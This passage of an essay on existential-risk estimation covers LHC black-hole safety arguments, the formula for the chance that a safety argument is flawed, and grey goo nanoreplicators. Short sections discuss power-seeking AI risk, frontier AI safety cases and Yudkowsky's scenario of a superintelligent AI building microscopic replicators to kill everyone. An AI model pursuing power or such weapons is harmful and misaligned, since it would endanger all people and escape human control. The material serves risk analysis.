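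Plaga was right that this range remained open. But the scenario relies on the model for black holes near the crossover, where it is least trustworthy. Casadio and colleagues found that a black hole's radius would suddenly shrink there by 19 orders of magnitude, which they took as a sign that physicists need a better description. Plaga conceded that nobody knows the shape of black holes in this range. The huge power output therefore looks more like an artifact of using the model where it is unreliable than a real effect.

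Plaga's other objection is stronger and identifies a real gap in the evidence from stars. Giddings and Mangano considered only black holes with masses at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because the theory is unreliable for lighter ones. Lighter ones might collide with matter less often than expected and pass through white dwarfs. The reply did not address this possibility. However, such a black hole would still have to be stable, neutral and slow enough for the Earth to capture.

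Plaga suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in steps of about a factor of two and check for danger before each increase, rather than abandon the machine. The energy did rise in stages, but for reasons unrelated to black holes. A faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnets soon after the launch in 2008, and CERN ran the LHC at no more than 8 TeV until 2013, then refitted it for 13 TeV.

### A collider seven times as powerful

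Results from the LHC have since made it less likely that the collider can produce black holes. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, report that LHC searches put the energy at which gravity becomes strong (the Planck mass) above 3.5 TeV. They expect a true black hole to have at least five times the Planck mass, which would be 17.5 TeV. The LHC was designed for 14 TeV, so by this standard it cannot make black holes.

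CERN has considered building a 100 TeV collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the safety analysis for such a machine, again assuming that Hawking radiation does not exist. If there are three or more extra dimensions, a black hole inside the Earth would still take longer to grow dangerously large than the solar system will last. A single extra dimension would be dangerous only if its curvature had a finely tuned value. The remaining case to analyze was two extra dimensions.

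If the black holes kept their charge, white dwarfs would stop them at any energy. Producing heavier black holes takes more energetic cosmic rays, which are rarer, but the evidence would fail only if fewer than about one in 67,000 of those cosmic rays were protons. The measured proportion is much higher. Sokolov and Pshirkov therefore concluded that the collider could not produce stable charged black holes.

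For neutral black holes, the evidence from white dwarfs is weaker. More energetic cosmic rays make faster black holes, and above some speed even a heavy white dwarf cannot stop them. Sokolov and Pshirkov found that white dwarfs rule out Planck masses below 7.3 TeV. The collider could make black holes if the Planck mass is as high as about 14 TeV, so white dwarfs do not rule out the range in between. Better data on cosmic rays would hardly help, because even if all cosmic rays were protons, the limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV.

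At the limit of 7.3 TeV, a white dwarf would have stopped about one black hole in a billion years. As with the lunar bounds, the survival of a single star is weak evidence at the limit. Examining several stars strengthens the evidence. The number of trapped black holes also seems to fall so steeply near the limit that a stricter standard would probably lower the limit only slightly.

Neutron stars are dense enough to stop almost any black hole, but their magnetic fields keep the most energetic cosmic rays away, so Sokolov and Pshirkov had to consider black holes made elsewhere in space that then hit a neutron star. This gave a lower limit of between 4.1 and 5.4 TeV, depending on the proportion of protons in cosmic rays. They named two kinds of evidence that could improve the limit. Magnetic fields don't deflect neutrinos, so neutrinos above 100,000 TeV would make black holes directly on neutron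 stars, but as of 2016 the most energetic neutrino detected from space had less than a tenth of that energy. Astronomers might also find old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of our galaxy, where cosmic rays would make many black holes.

Sokolov and Pshirkov called the uncovered range "some loophole". It affects only the astronomical evidence, since they regard black hole evaporation as an inevitable consequence of quantum theory. Even so, the evidence from white dwarfs that covered the worrying cases at 14 TeV does not cover all of them at 100 TeV, so the safety case for one collider can't simply be reused for the next.

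### Taking the question to court

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the obstacles facing people who asked courts to stop the LHC. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from legal process in its host countries, Switzerland and France. In 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* for lack of jurisdiction. By the time Johnson wrote, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

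American law also largely leaves government laboratories to judge their own experiments. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that people generally cannot sue the federal government without its consent. One statute allows many negligence claims, but it excludes decisions left to an agency's discretion and offers only money after the damage, which would not help if the Earth were destroyed. Another lets courts review agencies' decisions, but Congress wrote it with regulation in mind, and it contains almost nothing about experiments.

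US agencies have applied risk standards that are hard to reconcile. Johnson notes that regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy started Brookhaven's collider after a review that had at first treated a one-in-10,000 bound on the chance of catastrophe as comfortable.

A judge who heard such a case would depend on experts, and it may be impossible to find experts with no stake in the outcome, as Kent wanted. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists do research there, and Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances. Mangano worked at CERN and sat on the safety group that relied on his paper. Giddings was expecting a visiting position there while he worked on the paper. Johnson places all five members of the group in CERN's Theory Division, but the group's review lists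 one of them, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. Critics who believe the experiment might kill them also have a stake in the outcome.

Besides the chance of argument failure, Johnson sees a risk that a safety calculation will depend on facts the experiment is meant to discover, such as whether extra dimensions exist.

Johnson also thinks that the changing case for the LHC's safety could be evidence of bias. Physicists first said that colliders could not make black holes, then that the black holes would evaporate, and then that white dwarfs showed they were harmless. John Ellis, a member of the 2008 group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion" because they always came back to cosmic rays. His remark is damaging, but it also understates the work, because the simple comparison with cosmic rays fails for neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano found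 and published cases in which the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years. If they had only wanted to reassure the public, they could have stopped at the argument that black holes would evaporate.

Since a judge cannot redo the physics, Johnson proposed in 2009 that courts examine how the assurance could have gone wrong. They would ask whether the underlying theory is secure, whether the scientists could have made mistakes, been too credulous or neglected something, and whether bias or outside influence affected them. A layperson can investigate much of this. In 2007, for example, one of the LHC's magnet units failed in a test because its designers had overlooked what the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed the error. Although the failure had no bearing on black holes, it is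 a good reason not to treat repeated review by colleagues as proof.

Johnson argued in 2016 that generalist judges may be better placed than agencies to weigh small chances of enormous harm, and that they should not defer to an agency's view of its own experiment. The argument is persuasive on conflicts of interest, because judges routinely assess the motives of witnesses. It is weaker on the physics. A judge could see that Giddings and Mangano had answered Plaga's first objection and not his second, but would still need a physicist to explain how much the second matters.

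## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

Collider safety reports give the chance of disaster on the assumption that their own reasoning is correct. In April 2008, five months before the LHC started up, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to this in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog. Ord wrote that physicists of the 1880s would have seen no chance that an experiment could curve space and time, because Newton's mechanics did not allow it. In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), the researcher Anders Sandberg called the point simple but important, and added that it was unclear what kind of estimate would be right. Later that year Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand turned the idea into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*, and a journal version followed in 2010.

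### The missing term

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if it has a serious flaw. The argument either has such a flaw or it doesn't, so there are two kinds of case in which a catastrophe could happen. The probability of each is the chance of being in that case multiplied by the chance of catastrophe there. Adding the two gives

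P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If further work lowered the report's own figure to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move. The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small. With the same chance of a flaw, a reported risk of 10% would become 9.99%.

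Johnson gives the extreme example of a talk at Oxford in which Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in connection with black holes at the LHC. A footnote in Johnson's chapter explains that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The figure measures the strength of the evidence from that star, assuming the astrophysics is right. It can't serve as an estimate of the risk of disaster, because nobody can be that sure of the astrophysics.

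The idea also applies outside physics. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, separates the confidence a model gives from the confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. In the opening example, an election model gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. A sensible person would bet at much less extreme odds, because election models fail more often than once in a billion.

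### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory, such as Newton's account of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and a decision about which other planets to include. Finally, someone has to do the calculation. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

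P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Requiring a theory to be adequate is weaker than requiring it to be true. Newton's theory is false, but it predicts the paths of asteroids well enough for this purpose, though it fails completely for electrons in atoms. Ord's blog post set a stricter requirement, treating the known conflict between relativity and quantum mechanics as a reason to distrust the LHC calculations. That conflict undermines a safety argument only if it affects something the argument depends on.

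Calculation errors are the easiest to count. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, the typical study found errors in about 5% of drug administrations. Between 15 and 40% of those errors were wrong doses, so staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues supposed that risk analysts make fewer arithmetic errors because they are more skilled and have more time to check their work, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower. They took one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable estimate. But about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

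A model can fail by leaving out something important, as when the designers of Castle Bravo treated a reactive ingredient as inert. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives the example of a worry that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that worry, however careful the calculations are.

Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He made no allowance for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. A physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling mistake, so whether an error counts as one of theory or of modelling depends on what people know at the time.

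Ord and colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often a whole argument fails. Journals had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but Cokol and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since a flaw leads to retraction only if it is serious and somebody notices it. They also acknowledge that physics may be more reliable than medicine. One in a thousand is therefore a defensible guess for a typical paper, but nobody has measured the rate for arguments about global catastrophe.

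### Thirty steps to a supernova

The supernova bound on strangelets takes about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

Ord and colleagues wrote that this would "easily overshadow" the published risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years. At their own rate of one mistake per thousand calculations, the chance of an error would be 3%.

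To compare the 0.3% chance of error with the published bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of disaster, one has to multiply the 0.3% by P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The possibility of a flaw then adds more than the published bound only if P(X|¬A) is above about seven in a million. P(X|¬A) may well exceed this low threshold, but that needs an argument. Many errors in a 30-step calculation would change the answer by only a factor of two or three, or would overstate the risk.

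The early reviews had one serious flaw, which was that they ignored observer selection effects. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction. Ord and colleagues accepted it, but Kent pointed out in his reply to Tegmark and Bostrom about the Earth's formation date that the correction works for vacuum decay and not for most other dangers. Serious flaws in both the argument and its correction support the view that such flaws are common. Neither flaw revealed any actual danger, which suggests that P(X|¬A) may be small.

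For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They assumed for the sake of argument that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|¬A) would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantive argument. If the chance of a flaw were one in 1,000, the limit would be 0.015%. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, and called for an interdisciplinary group to study the missing terms and the value of future generations.

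### Pencils and tomato sauce

If no argument is ever perfectly certain, this reasoning might seem to forbid everything. Carroll (2008), in *Talking About LHC Safety*, compares the LHC to a jar of tomato sauce that just might contain a virus able to kill everyone. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a blog post about the paper, drew a similar parody from a reader called Rob Adams. Adams proposed the "pencilet", a pencil that turns all matter into pencil if dropped fast enough. He gave physicists a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong to reject pencilets, and pencilets a one in ten chance of being real in that case. Multiplying gives a risk of one in 100,000. (Adams put the expected deaths in the millions, but his figures give 60,000.)

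Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel. Carroll uses the same symmetry when he imagines aliens who will destroy the Earth unless physicists turn the LHC on. The reply works for pencils, which people have also been dropping for centuries, but not for strangelets and black holes. Physicists had proposed mechanisms for those in published papers, and there is no equally detailed story in which leaving the LHC off destroys the Earth.

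Some dangers are far-fetched but not absurd. Sandberg, in *My adventures in demonology*, considers ignoring any risk below one in ten billion, which means less than one expected death, but doubts that a sharp boundary exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risks including AI, recommends relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. This would let us dismiss pencilets, but it is less helpful when experts disagree, as Plaga did with Giddings and Mangano.

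Ord and colleagues also address the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower than reported. They argue that a risk of one in a billion can fall very little but rise a great deal. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) derives a related effect for the bell curve. Suppose disaster strikes if some quantity lands more than five standard deviations above its average, which has a chance of about 0.3 in a million. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 20% larger or 20% smaller than believed. If it is smaller, disaster becomes practically impossible, and if it is larger, the chance rises to about 15 in a million. The average is nearly 8 in a million, about 27 times the original figure, even though the error was equally likely in either direction.

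The answer is weaker for collider figures because most of them are upper bounds, so the real risk may still be below the bound even if the argument is flawed.

The same reasoning also weakens alarming estimates. Sandberg points out that most papers in theoretical physics never lead anywhere, and gives a typical one about a 1% chance of being right. A paper that predicts certain catastrophe is therefore probably a false alarm, though it is still a good reason to look more closely.

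The argument also applies to itself, and Ord and colleagues did the calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a report's one in a billion at face value. There is still a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million, so the combined estimate is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even someone who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore multiply the reported risk by about a hundred.

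The most damaging objection is that nobody can know P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) separates "established" probabilities, which rest on sound principles and frequency records, from "fictive" ones, which rest on merely assumed principles, and thinks it would be folly to act on the fictive kind. But this standard would also rule out the published safety bounds, since there are no frequency records for collider catastrophes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have to use rough expert judgment.

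### When a proof of safety fails

A flaw in a proof of safety does not by itself create a danger. Randall, a reader of Schneier on Security, imagined publishing a paper to show that its author would never be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, it doesn't follow that the author has a one in 10,000 chance of being impaled.

People often overlook the difference between the chance that a safety argument is wrong and the chance of catastrophe. One commenter on the blog post *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* asked how often the majority view in science has been overturned, and from that guessed a one in a thousand chance that the LHC would destroy us. Johnson used error rates of one in ten and one in a hundred, and argued that the chance of a flawed assessment accounts for most of the ceiling on the LHC's risk. He concedes that a mistaken assessment would not make the collider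 dangerous. His ceiling is valid, but it amounts to treating catastrophe as certain if the safety argument is wrong, that is, setting P(X|¬A) at 1. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths, which is far too pessimistic to guide a decision.

Sandberg suggests a better starting point, which is that if a safety argument fails, the estimated risk returns to roughly what it would have been if nobody had made the argument. For the unicorn, that is practically zero. For strangelets, it depends on how many unlikely conditions the disaster needs and on the evidence that doesn't depend on the failed argument. For example, if someone found an arithmetical mistake in the supernova bound, there would still be good theoretical reasons to think that strangelets are positively charged.

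P(X|¬A) therefore depends heavily on the kind of flaw. If the flaw is an arithmetic error, the theory still gives good reasons to expect no disaster, and P(X|¬A) may be tiny. If the theory itself is wrong, those reasons may no longer hold. Most of the remaining risk probably lies in failures of theory, where the evidence is thinnest. Ord and colleagues give figures for errors in hospital doses and for retracted papers, but only a few anecdotes about theories like Kelvin's.

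The history of collider reviews gives a little direct evidence about P(X|¬A). Besides the two flaws over observer selection, reviewers wrongly said in 1999 that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, and the supernova bound did not cover short-lived strangelets. As far as anyone knows, none of these four flaws hid a real danger. But even if they counted as four independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on P(X|¬A) would be 53%.

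A recent dispute over longtermism, the view that affecting the far future should be a priority, concerns the same unknown. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argued that a highly credible model can't establish that little is at stake if a rival model with enormous stakes has even a 1% chance of being right. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that doubt about one model doesn't justify giving any particular rival a probability of 1%. Countless dramatic claims can be made about the future, and most are incompatible with one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. One of Thorstad's examples is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell answered that he used the 1% only to illustrate how expected value works.

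Thorstad's point is a good reason not to pick one in a thousand for P(X|¬A) merely because it sounds modest. A safety argument can be wrong in many ways, few of which end with the destruction of the Earth. But strangelets and black holes are better supported than endless carols. Witten proposed strange matter for reasons unrelated to colliders, and the theorists who predicted black holes at the LHC hoped to study them. Ord and colleagues were right to ask for an argument before anyone assumes that P(X|¬A) is small, but assuming that it is large requires an argument too.

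### Making a flaw less likely

The formula also shows why several independent arguments are better than one. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With three, the chance that all are flawed is one in a million. If the three layers of the black hole argument were like this, the limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow P(X|¬A) to be as high as 15%. But if all three rely on an assumption about physics that has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, P(X|¬A) has to be below 0.015% again. Whether the LHC meets the limit therefore depends largely on how much the layers have in common.

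Ord and colleagues think that replication, in which other people redo the work independently, is the most effective way to remove many errors. It should catch wrong units and miscopied numbers, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that everyone in the field shares. They also recommend testing a method's predictions where possible. For example, a method that predicts the rate of giant asteroid impacts should also predict the rate of small ones, which astronomers can observe. Such tests are of little use for vacuum decay because it has no small version to observe.

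Their last proposal, taken from the physicist Francesco Calogero, is to split the assessors into a blue team that tries to measure the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. Kent did part of the red team's job in his paper on strangelets, but he wrote as an outsider, and no formal process obliged the reviewers to answer him. Ord and colleagues believe such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

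All of this takes experts' time, and it is much easier to invent a danger than to rule one out. Sandberg found a new accelerator scenario called "dark fire" surprisingly hard to exclude. He therefore favours arguments that reason backwards from the disaster, such as the cosmic-ray argument, which covers many kinds of dangerous particle at once. An argument that covers ten dangers may be more useful than one that covers only one, even if it is half as likely to be correct.

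### Arguments about AI

In the debate over AI, people often examine arguments for danger rather than safety. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the claim that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, but identifies assumptions about objective morality that would defeat it. Because those assumptions may or may not be true, the risk is lower than the argument alone implies but not zero. Häggström estimates it at around 10% over the next hundred years.

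*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a probability for each premise in a chain that ends in catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith calls the resulting estimates lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, which is the possibility covered by the second term of the formula. In 2022 Carlsmith put the overall probability above 10%, and at that level hidden flaws change the total much less than they do for colliders.

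*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which humanity has several layers of protection against AI, and catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Grossi argues that the structural relationships between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first appears to someone with no idea how reliable each layer is. This resembles the problem of shared assumptions in the LHC's three layers.

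AI developers also make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a given use. A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes expressing confidence in that claim as a probability, so that a developer can see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work. The paper tries this on the "inability" argument that a system is safe from misuse in cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary skill.

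P(X|¬A) is probably much higher for an AI inability argument than for a collider safety argument, although the harm may be far smaller. A mistake about what an AI system can do would leave a capable tool available to people who are already looking for one, whereas a mistake about white dwarfs would not make black holes any more likely to form.

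## Self-replicating nanomachines

Self-replicating nanomachines are hypothetical, unlike atomic bombs and colliders, where the dispute was about what real machines might set off. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", devices too small to see that would build things by putting molecules into place. Some might build copies of themselves. Drexler warned that if one escaped and could feed on living things, its descendants might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start this process.

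This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler wrote that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, but that they could wipe out all life and still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. The worry predates the name, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit the physicist Freeman Dyson with one of the earliest scientific warnings, in a 1972 lecture. The worry reached a much wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for giving up such research. According to Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Joy's essay introduced many campaign groups to the danger, and one of them called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

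Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later used molecular machines to illustrate what a superintelligent AI might build. Earlier fears were of an accident, but in his scenario the AI designs microscopic replicators as a weapon, and they spread around the world and then kill everyone. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical essay by a computational physicist, notes that Yudkowsky presented this as a "lower bound", the least that such an AI could do.

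### Limits on a runaway replicator

The main attempt to quantify the danger is *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, a collaborator of Drexler's. Freitas asked how fast replicators could eat the living world ("ecophagy" means eating the environment).

Limits on copying speed alone would offer little protection. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed the copying, the descendants of a single machine would use up the carbon in all living things in a little over two hours. Distance would slow them more, since machines drifting with the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. Most of that delay would disappear if they started from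 many places.

Replicators would also need energy and raw materials. Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy, so Freitas expected them to consume living things. Living matter on land holds about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what sunlight delivers to the same area in eight hours. Copying would slow down if the machines needed an element that is rare in nature. For the designs of the time, the worst shortage could have made copying up to 41 times slower, though Freitas thought better designs could avoid some of the shortages.

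The tightest limit in the paper is waste heat. Building anything releases heat, and machines that copy themselves quickly release it quickly:

heat output = mass of machines × heat released per kilogram built ÷ copying time

Freitas assumed that replication uses 100 million joules per kilogram of machines, about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds, each kilogram would give off a million watts of heat. Fifty million tonnes of them, 0.001% of the mass of all living things, would warm the planet by about 19°C.

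The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, the planet absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and has an average temperature of 281 kelvin (8°C). If it were four degrees warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more, so this is all the waste heat the machines could produce without warming it further. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter. Converting it at 100 MJ per kilogram would release 5 × 10²³ joules, and

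5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 20 months. If the machines let the planet warm by 19°C instead, the same division gives about four months. (Freitas gives seven, but he seems to count the heat twice.)

Faster-spreading machines would therefore be easier to detect. Freitas put the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements at about 4°C of warming, and satellite searches for hot spots might detect the machines sooner. Machines that spread slowly enough to stay cool would need many years, during which people could find them by taking samples. They would also have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimated would require destroying between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year. He concluded that monitoring would allow early detection in every scenario he had examined.

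### Which premises are assumptions

A few weeks later the cryptographer Hal Finney posted a critique to a futurists' mailing list. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for supplying hard numbers, then pointed out how much depends on the 100 MJ. Drexler had offered that figure for systems whose designers were not trying to save energy, but anyone who wanted to escape notice would try. Plants already do better, at about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take in. (Carbon makes up less than a quarter of living matter, so the figure per kilogram of plant is nearer 9 MJ, and Finney's objection is stronger than he made it.)

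The time needed is proportional to the heat released, so more efficient machines would shorten the warning a great deal:

| Heat released per kilogram built | Time to convert the biosphere with 4°C of warming | With 19°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours |

Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Freitas had anticipated this objection, answering that nobody had a design anywhere near this efficient and that a machine able to eat everything would be complicated and probably wasteful. This is a reasonable forecast about early machines, but it depends on the limits of engineering capability, and the physical limit is about a thousand times weaker. Better engineering might therefore cut the warning time from months to hours.

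Yudkowsky, who had commented on a draft of Freitas's paper, agreed with Finney and also questioned one of Freitas's assumptions. Freitas's main figure for airborne replicators powered by sunlight assumed that a single radiation strike would disable one. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that this assumption is cautious when trying to prove that such machines could work, but incautious when trying to cap how fast they could multiply, because sturdier machines might multiply faster. Giddings and Mangano later faced the same difficulty with black holes.

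The airborne case is a problem for Freitas even on his own assumptions. He assumed that someone would detect the machines when they blocked 1% of sunlight, and calculated that they would block all of it only about three and a half hours later. That would be enough time only if the defences were already in place.

Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy. The paper proposes, among other defences, 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would inspect every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. Finney thought that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anyone built such a system. It is indeed odd to assume that some of the most advanced machines imaginable would be available to fight replicators less efficient than grass.

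Freitas was less complacent than this criticism suggests. He called for satellite surveillance, a long research programme on defences and an immediate moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators. His heat limit is sound for the conversion of most of the living world, but it does not cover mass killing by a much smaller quantity of machines. He acknowledged that deliberate attacks were a more difficult problem.

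### Bacteria as a natural experiment

Bacteria already copy themselves under the same physical limits. The fastest double every 15 to 20 minutes. If one cell and its descendants kept doubling at that rate, they would outweigh everything else alive in about a day and a half. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria are alive now, and bacteria have existed for billions of years without consuming the biosphere, because they run out of food, they need the right temperature and acidity, and each kind can digest only certain things.

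This record is strong evidence that ordinary mutation will not produce an all-consuming microbe. Whether it also limits what an engineer could design depends on why bacteria are as they are. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that living things set only a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. It proceeds by small changes, and each one generally has to be useful by itself. Suppose an improvement needs five genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so the combination has almost no chance of spreading. An engineer can make all five changes at once.

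The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck and back up because it evolved in fish, which have no necks. Aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can.

An aircraft outperforms a bird at one task, but it can't find its own fuel, repair itself or reproduce. A self-replicating nanomachine in the wild would have to do all three, which bacteria already do well. Some of the limitations of bacteria may be accidents of evolution that a designer could remove, but others may be real trade-offs. For example, a bacterium that can digest more kinds of food also has more machinery to copy. We can't tell from the evolutionary record which limitations are which. The same uncertainty applies to mirror bacteria, which are much closer to existing biology.

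### Could anyone build one?

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the best-known argument about feasibility, an exchange of four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because a tool for moving single atoms would itself be made of atoms, so its fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

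Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (which build a cell's proteins) work without them. His assemblers would similarly bring reactive molecules together and let the atoms bond as they normally do. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they need water, and that chemistry in water can't make most of the materials used in modern technology. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that works without water, Smalley said, he was describing "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

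Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and that machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by holding the molecules in the right positions. In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably very short, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

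Smalley claimed a physical limit, but most of his evidence was for a capability limit. His argument about fingers, if correct, rules out one kind of tool. His later arguments amount to saying that nobody knew how to do the chemistry, which was true and remains a serious objection. This does not show that the chemistry is impossible, and Smalley went too far in treating Drexler's failure to supply a working method as a tacit admission that none existed. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in a dozen years, but that shows only that his proposal had survived theoretical criticism.

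Both men also had practical reasons for their positions. Smalley worried that talk of doomsday would undermine public support for nanotechnology, while Drexler wanted the government to fund work on molecular manufacturing.

In 2004 Drexler himself turned against the grey goo story. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines and would be simpler and more efficient without them. A factory can make parts for another factory without either being able to operate outdoors. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology. Runaway replicators were still possible in theory, but there was no industrial reason to build anything like one.

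This addresses the risk of an accident well, but not the risk that someone deliberately builds a runaway replicator, which is the case that matters for AI. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, written to help a charitable funder choose priorities, similarly concluded that grey goo would require deliberate design, and that it is highly uncertain whether anyone could make it.

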